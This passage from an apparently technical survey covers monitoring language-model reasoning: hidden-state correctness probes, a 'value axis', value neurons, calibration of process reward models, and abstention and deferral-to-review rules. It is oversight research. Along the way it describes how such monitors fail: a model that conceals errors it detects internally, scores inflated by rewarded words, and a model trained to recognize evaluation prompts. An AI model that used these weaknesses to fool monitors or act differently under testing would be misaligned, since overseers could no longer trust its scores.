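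Yuan and colleagues used a probe to predict, from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B (a small open model) at the end of its first reasoning step, whether its final answer would be wrong. The probe was much more accurate than a classifier based on word frequencies. The model's stated confidence was not a useful predictor, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong responses and 4.87 on right ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them.

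Other studies compared probes with stronger text classifiers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave their text classifier eleven features, including how often the model checks its work or changes direction. They had decided in advance to count a probe as using hidden information only if its AUROC exceeded the classifier's by at least 0.05, and their probe did not meet that threshold. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, for the task and compared it with a probe. Both read only the first 48 tokens of responses to logic questions, and Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer. This exclusion matters because in an earlier version of the test, 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion in the part the probe read.

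| Study | What the probe covers | Probe AUROC | Text reader | Text reader AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | First reasoning step | 0.79 | Word frequencies | 0.59 |
| Subhnil and colleagues (8-billion model) | Whole response | 0.81 | Eleven text features | 0.77 |
| Kirin, first question set | First 48 tokens | 0.76 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.77 |
| Kirin, second question set | First 48 tokens | 0.68 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.70 |

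The gap disappears with the strongest text reader, so the claim of concealment probably rests largely on comparison with weaker ones. But text readers can be more sensitive than the probe to how responses are labelled. When Kirin labelled the first set by each response's first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.52 while the probe's stayed at 0.78.

Question difficulty explains much of the probe's remaining predictive power. On the second set, a baseline that combined the probabilities of the sampled tokens with simple facts about the question, such as how many steps its proof needed, had an AUROC of 0.68, the same as the probe. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by 0.05, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

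Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin's probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it does detect something about the particular attempt. But the word-frequency reader did so in 75%. The probe was right in 76% of pairs where the wrong response would commit to an answer sooner, but only 52% of the others, which is near chance. It may therefore be partly detecting how soon a response will commit to an answer. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to show any effect.

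Yuan and colleagues' results show the same drop when difficulty is held constant. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 across different problems. On 18 problems where the model gave both right and wrong responses, the gap between the scores of right and wrong responses corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. When the probe chose among twelve responses to each problem, it got 62% right, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

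A probe that mostly measures difficulty is useful for picking out hard questions, as V0 is. Its AUROC across questions overstates how well it would detect that an attempt at an ordinary question had gone wrong.

### The value axis

The probes described so far learn from graded answers. Jiang and colleagues instead looked for a general signal of being on the right track in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule and from then on satisfies it on the first try.

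They took the first paragraph written after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the text after the dash is on course for a reward that the earlier words had not yet secured. The *value axis* is the difference between the average hidden states on the two sides, averaged over all conversations:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{conversations}}\left(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}\right).$$

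To score new text, they measured how closely its hidden states point in this direction, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The score isn't a probability, so an overseer would have to calibrate it before treating it as one.

The axis separated the tokens before and after the key token with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules the team had not used to build it. Position could explain part of this, since the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. The AIME tests are therefore more informative. The team had Qwen3-8B solve 455 problems and then asked it, 100 times per problem, whether its answer was correct. The axis separated the problems where the model mostly replied "yes" from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures agreement with the model's stated confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong.

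The drop in value mentioned earlier came just before words that signal a change of course, such as "Wait" or "Actually". To test whether the axis influences behaviour, Jiang and colleagues *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its hidden states as it ran. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that its answer was correct. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same steering made it say "yes" less often, so the direction doesn't simply promote the word "yes". Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. In coding, high-value steering shortened the solutions and removed comments.

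The tests on code are the best clue to what the axis measures. The axis scored working programs higher than damaged versions, but it separated them better when the damage was shuffled lines or variable names cut to single letters than when it was real bugs or syntax errors. A program with single-letter names usually still works, so its lower score suggests that the axis responds partly to how orderly the code looks.

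Training can also change what has high value on the axis. The team trained 50 copies of the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. Each copy learned to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. That word had the highest score on the list in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2% afterwards. The change appeared when the word was in the model's response but not when it was in the user's prompt, which is consistent with the axis carrying a signal about the model's own course of action.

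The effect also appeared in unrelated work. When the team told the trained models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they had under high-value steering. Other words did not have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. A monitor based on this axis could therefore score a program higher because it contains a rewarded word that has nothing to do with whether the program works.

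Context can also raise the score. Jiang and colleagues built a second axis for a 49-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to recognize prompts from a fictional evaluation company. The trained model scored clearly higher on those prompts than on ordinary ones, while the original model scored almost the same on both. If such a model were being monitored, its scores during testing would be a poor guide to its normal scores in use.

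### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the hidden state a value estimate needs. They trained a small two-layer network to predict value from the hidden states, moving each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the final grade. They then removed the inputs with the least weight. With less than 1% of the inputs left, the network predicted about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, each of which is one number in the hidden state.

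The main test reads these neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, the neurons' average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state and 0.52 for stated confidence. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it predicted better than the neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 average also uses the best number of neurons for each case, which inflates it. Readings at the end of the response were more accurate, with AUROCs mostly above 0.8.

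A second probe predicts the TD error from one paragraph to the next, with Monte Carlo values as the reference. Again, a small set of inputs was enough, which Xu and colleagues call *dopamine neurons* after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. In one example, the activity of a single neuron dipped just as the model made a logical error. When the probe chose among four candidates for each paragraph, accuracy on competition mathematics averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice. But the team trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3, so the results don't show whether it could find such paragraphs in a normal response, which an alarm would need to do.

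Value neurons transfer to some extent. The sets found with three different benchmarks overlapped more than chance would predict, as did the sets in two models trained from the same base. This could save an overseer some work after a model update, although the old probe's scores may not stay accurate even if the neurons overlap.

The team tested for a causal role by setting 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model that normally got 75.2% of competition problems right, removing value neurons cut accuracy to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. The team also tested one layer on other tasks, where removing value neurons cut scores on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

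The lower scores are weak evidence that the neurons represent value, because damage to anything essential for reasoning would lower them in the same way. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some value neurons may just be ones with unusually large activations. The contrast with factual recall may also arise because small errors can build up over a long solution, while a fact takes only a few words to state.

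### Confidence or correctness

An overseer most needs a warning when the model is wrong but shows no doubt, and a signal that only tracks the model's confidence would fail in those cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a signal tracks more than confidence, though it uses multiple-choice factual questions instead of long reasoning.

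GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered 1,000 questions, and its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to the option it chose. It then answered the same questions with an extra option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. The model's stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though it was a worse guide to whether the answer was right.

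The causal test involved steering Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, along a confidence direction. The direction came from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all answered correctly, so that it could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Moving from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme cut the model's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0% and lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered from 59.2% to 53.7%.

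In a statistical analysis, a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the steering effect. That result is nearly guaranteed by the setup, because the model abstains exactly when the abstain option has the highest probability. The steering direction also came from cases chosen by the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so it may partly encode readiness to answer. The prediction from the first round avoids both problems because that round had no abstain option.

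Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the model's confidence, but their AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.59. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, and the hidden states contained no further information about correctness that helped predict them. The results showed no sign of a more accurate internal record of which answers were right.

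Correctness probes do better in mathematics, with AUROCs around 0.8. One reason may be that a model can check its work there, so its confidence matches its actual success more closely than it does for half-remembered facts. Successfully reading a model's internal state does not mean that one can predict its behaviour, a caution from *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) that applies to all these probes.

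Subhnil and colleagues studied which mathematical errors a correctness probe misses. They used Monte Carlo continuations to sort wrong responses by how they failed. In some, a single step ended a real chance of success, and almost no continuation recovered after it. In others, the model still had a chance of success at every point they checked. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the final score, the probe on their 8-billion-parameter model missed 81% of the first kind and 47% of the second. It missed about the same share of responses to problems that had been beyond the model from the start. The probe was well calibrated overall because wrong responses were a minority of the data. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong responses but also raise more false alarms.

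One would expect this pattern from a confidence signal. After an undetected fatal mistake, a model can continue smoothly, while a model that can still recover may visibly waver between answers. But the probe's training may be partly responsible. The team trained another probe on the same hidden states, using Monte Carlo values as the labels for wrong responses. The first probe had scored a response with a fatal step above a still-recoverable one 76% of the time, and the new probe did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the drop. The hidden states therefore contain some information about fatal errors that a probe trained only on final grades does not use. However, no single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that uses only the length of the response.

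## Whether the scores are calibrated probabilities

A monitor with a fixed threshold needs calibrated scores. Formally, a score $r$ is calibrated if, for every number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid r = \alpha) = \alpha.$$

*SWE-RM* (2025) applies this definition to complete trajectories of software-writing agents. A partial solution counts as "correct" if the policy goes on to reach the right answer.

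The probability is an average over some set of cases, so a scorer can be calibrated for one policy and mix of problems but not for another. Suppose a scorer gives 0.6 to two kinds of prefix, one with a true value of 0.9 and the other with a true value of 0.3. It is calibrated on an equal mix of the two, where the average true value is 0.6, but on a set that contains only the second kind, its scores are twice the true value.

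### Why raw scores are too high

Park and colleagues measured calibration for six policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Qwen models, and two "R1" models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They used problems from MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM with 7 billion parameters. They compared its score for each prefix with the prefix's Monte Carlo value, estimated from eight continuations.

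For the policy R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE of the raw scores was 0.110 on MATH500 and 0.508 on AIME. Nearly all of the AIME error was overestimation. Prefixes whose scores were too high contributed 0.402 of the total Brier score of 0.414.

Unfamiliar problems are one cause of miscalibration. Qiao and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving a geometry dataset out of a scorer's training while keeping the source of the continuations the same. The scorer's errors centred on zero on a familiar dataset but were much larger on the geometry problems.

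On their project page, Park and colleagues also attribute the miscalibration to using a PRM trained on a strong model's continuations to score a weaker policy. On MATH500, the ECE was 0.279 for Llama-3.2-1B but 0.098 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a close relative of the models that supplied the PRM's training continuations. But on AIME, the most accurate of the six policies, R1-Qwen-7B, had the highest ECE, and the least accurate, Llama-3.2-1B, had the lowest. This may be because the small model makes obvious mistakes, which the PRM scores low, while the stronger model's failures look sound.

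Zhang and colleagues also trained the scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to find wrong steps rather than to estimate probabilities. They labelled a step correct if any of eight continuations succeeded, and kept a solution for training only if a second language model agreed on where the error was. Without that agreement filter, a scorer that had learned these labels perfectly would give a prefix with a true value of 0.1 a score of about 0.57 ($1 - 0.9^8$).

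### What an inflated score costs

Park and colleagues use the scores to decide how many attempts a policy should make at a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one correct attempt with probability $C$, the policy needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. At $C = 0.99$, a score of 0.9 calls for 2 attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, the policy needs 44. With only 2, its chance of getting even one right is 19%.

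A monitor that relied on the same score would miss failures. Suppose 100 prefixes all have a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.1. A monitor that flags scores below 0.5 would flag none of them, although about 90 of the attempts would fail.

Errors this large do occur. In one test, Park and colleagues set the number of attempts at each problem, up to 64, from the PRM's raw score before the policy had written anything. The average on AIME was 1.25 attempts. The formula gives a single attempt only when the score is at least 0.99, so at least three-quarters of the AIME problems must have had scores that high. The six policies' success rates on AIME ranged from 0.4% to 14%.

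One would expect this from a scorer trained to find wrong steps, because an empty solution contains none. The average number of attempts was also identical for all six policies, since the PRM receives only the problem, not which model will attempt it.

### Recalibrating with quantiles

Park and colleagues correct the scores by fine-tuning the PRM on responses from the policy it will score. They take 500 problems from MATH's training set, sample eight responses to each from the policy, and cut each response into prefixes, one for each step. The policy then generates eight continuations from every prefix. The fraction that reach the right answer, $\tilde p$, is the label for that prefix.

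They then replace the PRM's output layer, which computes one number for "good" and one for "bad" and converts them into a single probability. The new layer has three outputs, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, because the success rate should fall below it for only one prefix in ten. The new layer's initial weights are the old "good" weights minus the old "bad" ones, so all three outputs start equal to the old score.

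Finally, they train the new layer, along with small adjustments to every fourth layer of the network, to minimize the *weighted quantile loss*. For outputs $r_1, \dots, r_J$ at quantile levels $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_J$, this is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\beta_j \max(0,\ \tilde p - r_j) + (1-\beta_j)\max(0,\ r_j - \tilde p)\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Raising an output slightly increases the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$ for each label below it and decreases the loss at a rate of $\beta$ for each label above it. These effects balance when a fraction $\beta$ of the labels lies below the output, which makes the output the $\beta$-quantile of the labels.

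A label based on eight continuations only roughly estimates a prefix's true value. If the true value is exactly 0.5, two or fewer of the eight continuations will succeed about 14% of the time, and one or none about 4% of the time. The 10% quantile of the label is therefore 0.25, even though there is no uncertainty about the true value. A monitor that used the cautious output would therefore raise extra false alarms. Running more continuations per prefix would reduce this effect.

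### Why simpler corrections fail on unfamiliar problems

Three standard methods correct a score without retraining the PRM. *Temperature scaling* divides the score's log-odds by a constant. *Isotonic regression* fits a nondecreasing step function from scores to observed success rates. *Histogram binning* sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the success rate in its bin.

Temperature scaling is the most limited of these recalibration methods because it divides log-odds by a positive constant, which can't change their sign. A score of 0.9 can move towards 0.5 but never below it. If the true success rate for answers with that score is 0.1, a monitor that flags scores below 0.5 will still miss the failures.

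The other two methods can make larger corrections, but they too use only the old score. Suppose that prefixes with a score of 0.9 succeed 70% of the time on MATH and 10% of the time on AIME. A correction fitted on MATH would change 0.9 to about 0.7 on both benchmarks. The retrained PRM can score the two cases differently because it also uses the problem and how far the solution has progressed.

In Park and colleagues' tests, the standard methods often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were too high almost everywhere. They typically failed on AIME, where quantile regression substantially reduced the error without training on any AIME problems.

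### Testing the gains

The table gives the ECE for all six policies before and after recalibration, which uses the 50% quantile as the new score. For comparison, the last column estimates the ECE of a scorer that gives every case 0, meaning certain failure. This scorer's ECE equals the success rate, so the column lists each policy's average success rate on AIME, which should be close to its rate over prefixes.

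| Policy | MATH500, raw | MATH500, recalibrated | AIME, raw | AIME, recalibrated | AIME, always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
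| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.141 |

Recalibration cut the ECE on AIME by more than 70% for every policy. But the recalibrated scores were clearly better than always predicting failure only for R1-Qwen-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B they were clearly worse, with a Brier score of 0.041, compared with at most about 0.027 for always predicting failure.

A monitor that always predicts failure catches every failure, but it also flags every sound attempt, so it is useless for deciding what to review.

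Some high scores also remain unreliable after recalibration. Average calibration error (ACE) is like ECE but weights every bin equally, however few cases it contains. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, the ACE fell only from 0.458 to 0.399. The ECE fell much further, so the remaining large errors must be in bins with few cases. Most of the remaining Brier score also came from overestimates. These figures suggest that when the recalibrated scorer gives a high score on AIME, the score is often wrong, and a monitor would let those cases through.

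The MATH500 results are better evidence that the recalibrated scores are informative. When Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile to set the number of attempts, the hardest problems got about four times as many as the easiest. R1-Qwen-7B used 31% of the maximum number of attempts and got 85.7% of the problems right, compared with 86.4% when it always made 64 attempts. With the raw scores it got 75.7%, about the same as with a single attempt. On AIME, using the recalibrated scores resulted in 91% to 100% of the maximum number of attempts, so the scores did little to distinguish between problems.

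Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good ranking. Park and colleagues tried a second PRM, ReasonEval-7B, whose raw scores were already fairly well calibrated. Using it to choose the best of 64 attempts by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500 lowered accuracy from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%. Using the badly calibrated Qwen PRM instead raised accuracy to 86.4%. An overseer should therefore ask for a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside any calibration figure, especially where nearly every answer is wrong.

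### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so its predictions can be inconsistent, for example with the 10% quantile above the 50% quantile. It also predicts only the quantiles chosen before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses both problems with conditional optimal transport.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen measure of total movement. When the distributions are over single numbers and the measure is squared distance, the best way is to keep the values in order, matching lowest to lowest and highest to highest. The resulting map never decreases and can supply any quantile of the target distribution. Here the target is the distribution of success rates, and "conditional" means the map depends on the PRM's hidden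 state for the prefix. Ma and colleagues compute the map as the slope of a network that is convex in its input score. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross.

With the Qwen PRM, their method reduced the ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, while their version of quantile regression reduced it by 47% and 25%. That version trains only a linear layer and leaves the rest of the PRM unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method beats the one from Park and colleagues. The ECE of the raw scores also differs between the two papers. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, it is 0.770 in one and 0.508 in the other. The MATH500 results probably look better than they should, because they include problems used in training.

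The AIME errors were still large after the correction, with an ECE of 0.423 for R1-Qwen-7B. For all six policies, the ECE was higher than the success rate that Park and colleagues measured, so always predicting failure would probably have been better calibrated.

Ma and colleagues say their method requires an original scorer that already ranks cases well. If its scores are unreliable, recalibration can't recover the missing information. Their clearest failure was with another PRM, Math-Shepherd, whose average ECE on AIME worsened by 48%. For R1-Qwen-7B, the error rose from 0.220 to 0.550.

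The condition is reasonable, but poor ranking may not explain this failure. In tests by Park and colleagues, using Math-Shepherd to choose among R1-Qwen-7B's 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised accuracy from 14% to 30%, while using ReasonEval lowered it to zero. But optimal transport still improved ReasonEval's calibration on AIME by an average of 33%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because choosing among attempts at one problem is a narrower test than ranking prefixes from many problems.

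Another explanation is that Math-Shepherd's raw scores on AIME were much less inflated. Ma and colleagues fitted the map on MATH problems, which R1-Qwen-7B solves about three-quarters of the time, and the map may have raised AIME scores that were already closer to the truth. A correction fitted on other problems can worsen a scorer's calibration, so an overseer should measure calibration on the new problems before correcting the scores.

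### When the policy or the task changes

To label data for a new policy, the overseer can reuse the old problems but has to run new continuations. With 20 steps per response, the procedure from Park and colleagues takes $500 \times 8 \times 20 \times 8 = 640{,}000$ continuations for each policy. V0 avoids retraining because it takes a policy's past results as an input, but it scores only the prompt.

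Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested how well a much cheaper correction carries over. They work for FuturixAI, which built the scorer, a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a finished response and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The results therefore apply to the end of a response, not to its earlier prefixes. To correct the original score $p$, they multiply its log-odds by one constant and add another:

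$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

The calibration parameters $a$ and $b$ were fitted on 1,024 graded mathematics answers from four models, then left fixed while a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained. On the new model's answers, the scorer had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. These are good results for a model that the scorer had not been calibrated on and that was changing throughout training.

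When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on problems it had mostly failed, the scorer still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. But its average score was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, only about 58% of the answers it accepted would have been right.

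A drop in the success rate would produce some of this overconfidence on its own. If right answers become rarer, but the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same, the correct log-odds fall by the same amount for every score. Going from 36% right, as in the calibration data, to 17% lowers them by about 1.0, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.27. An overseer who knew the new success rate could make this adjustment without refitting the scorer. The adjustment would not be enough if wrong answers to hard problems also received different scores, for example because they were more convincing.

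Calibrating scores on a new task requires labels from that task. The constants fitted on mathematics reduced the scorer's ECE on general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and code, but on code it was still 0.142. Refitting on 100 graded code answers lowered it to 0.090. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the same procedure to an ordinary language model's answer probabilities, the mathematics fit worsened calibration on all four other tasks, raising the ECE on instruction following from 0.199 to 0.300. A correction can therefore transfer to new tasks for one scorer but not for another, even when both are built on the same underlying model, as these were.

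Recalibration also can't supply information that the scorer lacks. This scorer reads code without running it, so it can miss a bug that appears only in unusual cases. Before recalibration, only 74% of the code answers it scored above 0.9 were right.

A hundred labels were useful in the code test partly because 40% of the answers were wrong. If a system makes errors in 1% of its attempts, 100 graded attempts will contain about one failure, which is far too few to calibrate the low scores. The overseer would have to grade about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 failures, or choose harder cases and adjust for the difference in success rate.

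## Abstaining or calling for human review when value is low

An overseer with a value estimate must still decide how low the estimate can fall before handing the problem to a fallback. The rule from Davidov and colleagues mentioned earlier is to stop when the value falls below that of the fallback. They derive this rule by comparing two expected rewards.

### The stopping rule

They give the policy one extra action, abstaining, which ends the attempt and earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$. If the fallback is an expert who solves half of such problems, and review costs nothing, $r_\perp$ is 0.5. Suppose that at some prefix the policy abstains with probability $p$, and that continuing has an expected reward of $Q$. The expected reward at that prefix is

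$$p\,r_\perp + (1-p)\,Q.$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best choice is always to abstain when $Q$ is below $r_\perp$ and always to continue when $Q$ is above it.

The difficulty is that $Q$ depends on whether the policy will abstain later, so changing the rule also changes $Q$. Davidov and colleagues get around this by using the value of the original policy, which never abstains. Their rule, *dynamic value-thresholding*, checks before every token and stops if

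$$V(x, y_{1:t}; \pi) < r_\perp.$$

In the half-of-24 example with $r_\perp = 0.5$, the rule stops the policy only if it writes the multiplication sign, which lowers the value to 0.27. The expected reward is $0.82 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.5 \approx 0.87$, compared with 0.83 if the policy always finishes.

### What the proofs guarantee

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the rule does at least as well as both the original policy and sending every problem to the fallback. The proof works backwards from the last token. Where the value is below $r_\perp$, stopping earns more than continuing. Everywhere else the policy writes one more token. By the earlier steps of the proof, every prefix it can reach next is worth at least as much with the rule as without it, so the average over next tokens is at least as high too. The rule does strictly better than the original policy whenever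 that policy can reach a prefix with a value below $r_\perp$.

The comparison with a single check at a fixed token $k$ has a catch, because reasoning that looks poor can right itself. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $\tau$ the token at which the dynamic rule stops, and $V_{k-1}$ the value just before token $k$. Then

$$J_{\text{every token}} \ge J_{\text{only at } k} - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau < k\}\,\max(0,\ V_{k-1} - r_\perp)\big].$$

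The last term is the *recovery surplus*, the reward lost by stopping attempts that would have recovered by token $k$. Suppose the fallback in the half-of-24 example is worth 0.85. The dynamic rule stops immediately, because 0.83 is below 0.85, and gets a reward of 0.85. A rule that checks only after the operator appears gets an average of $0.82 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.85 \approx 0.93$. The surplus is the difference, about 0.08.

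The surplus is zero if the single check comes before any reasoning, or if low values can't recover by token $k$. Davidov and colleagues conclude in their slides that the dynamic rule beats a single check at any fixed position, but the theorem supports this only outside these two cases. A prefix with any chance of success has at least one continuation that reaches a correct answer, so some low values must eventually recover.

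The expected reward in these proofs doesn't count tokens, so an overseer with exact values would do best to wait until the answer is nearly complete, when its value is close to 0 or 1. The reasons to stop earlier are to save computation and, when an agent acts as it goes, to avoid harm from its next action.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible if the original policy is optimal. This has little bearing on real models. With right-or-wrong rewards, an optimal policy always reaches a right answer if one exists, so it never needs to abstain.

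When the rule stops an attempt partway through, the gain is at most the drop in value at the token that triggered the stop. The rule can therefore gain most where values drop abruptly, but the flat critics described earlier tend to miss those drops.

### Experiments with estimated values

To test the rule, Davidov and colleagues estimated value with a two-layer probe on the policy's final hidden states. They used two small open models as policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and took problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and OlympiadBench (competition problems).

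They compared the rule with three other ways of deciding when to abstain: a similar probe that reads a single position, the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it can answer, and a version of the model fine-tuned to choose between answering and abstaining. They applied each method either right after the prompt or after a fixed number of tokens (20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench).

The dynamic rule had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate. With 90% of OlympiadBench problems deferred, Phi-3 got 64% of the remaining answers right under the dynamic rule and 34% under the best alternative. Qwen got 91% and 75% right. With 70% of GSM8K problems deferred, Phi-3 reached 97.5% under the dynamic rule and 87.1% under the best fixed-position method, while Qwen reached 99.0% and 88.5%.

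Part of this advantage comes from the dynamic rule checking every accepted response up to its last token, while the alternatives use at most 100 tokens. None of the alternatives scores the finished response, so the results lack the comparison that matters most to an overseer who can wait until generation ends.

The rule also stops responses early, on average in the first half even at a 10% abstention rate. At abstention rates of 60% to 80% on GSM8K, it stopped after an average of only 16 to 34 tokens. A stop that early is more likely to reflect a hard problem or an unpromising start than a mistake in the reasoning.

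A probe trained on GSM8K ranked OlympiadBench responses nearly as well as one trained on OlympiadBench, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. Both sets are mathematics, so this doesn't show that a probe would transfer to other domains, such as legal reasoning.

Davidov and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates. On GSM8K, noise as large as the natural spread in responses' lowest estimates cut selective accuracy by about 1% to 2%, and twice as much noise cut it by 7% to 9%. Selective accuracy was more sensitive to noise on OlympiadBench. Random noise is a mild test because real estimators also make systematic errors, such as giving high estimates after a fatal mistake that the policy hasn't detected.

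The reward can measure something other than correctness, such as toxicity. In another experiment, Qwen continued 500 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection built to provoke offensive text. The reward was 1 if Claude, another language model, judged the full sentence non-toxic, and the fallback was a fixed refusal. Refusing 30% of the openings left no toxic continuations. The best alternative, asking the model itself, required refusing 60%.

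This experiment is the closest to oversight because the probe predicts harm before the policy finishes writing. However, the experiment is small, and finding no toxic sentences among about 350 is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%. The same AI judge also labelled both the training and the test data.

### What review costs

High selective accuracy can require a lot of review. The table converts the results into counts per 1,000 problems.

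| Policy and problems | Share deferred | Answered right | Answered wrong | Deferred, would have been right | Deferred, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 90% | 64 | 36 | 96 | 804 |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 90% | 91 | 9 | 339 | 561 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 10% | 828 | 72 | 42 | 58 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 10% | 828 | 72 | 52 | 48 |

Phi-3 solves about 160 of 1,000 OlympiadBench problems without abstention. When it defers 90% of them, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so it defers about 96 that it would have solved. Qwen solves about 430 without abstention and 91 when it defers 90%, so it defers about 339 that it would have solved. Deferring raises the total number of right answers only if the fallback solves more than about 11% of the problems Phi-3 defers, or more than about 38% of those Qwen defers.

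The rule reduces wrong answers from 840 to 36 for Phi-3 and from 570 to 9 for Qwen, but reviewers must review 900 problems for each model. On GSM8K they review only 100, and about half of those answers would have been correct without review.

Some of this review is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum that applies to any scorer. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of cases, and at most a share $\alpha$ of its released answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

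$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all cases. A perfect scorer reaches this minimum by withholding only wrong answers. To match Phi-3's 64% selective accuracy, a perfect scorer would have to defer 75% of the OlympiadBench problems. To match Qwen's 91%, it would have to defer 53%. The rule deferred 90% in both cases, so better value estimates could save much more review for Qwen than for Phi-3.

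### Setting the threshold

An overseer with a fixed amount of reviewer time can choose what share of responses to defer and set the threshold to match. To defer 10%, the overseer records the lowest value estimate in each of a sample of responses and sets the threshold so that 10% of these minimums fall below it. When Davidov and colleagues set the threshold on half of their test data and applied it to the other half, the actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

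A quota that sends the 10% of responses with the lowest minimum value estimates to review depends only on how the responses are ranked, so it selects the same ones even if every estimate is too high, as long as the order is right. But it doesn't limit how many wrong answers get through. If the system uses a fixed threshold instead, one set on easy problems may send far too many hard ones to review.

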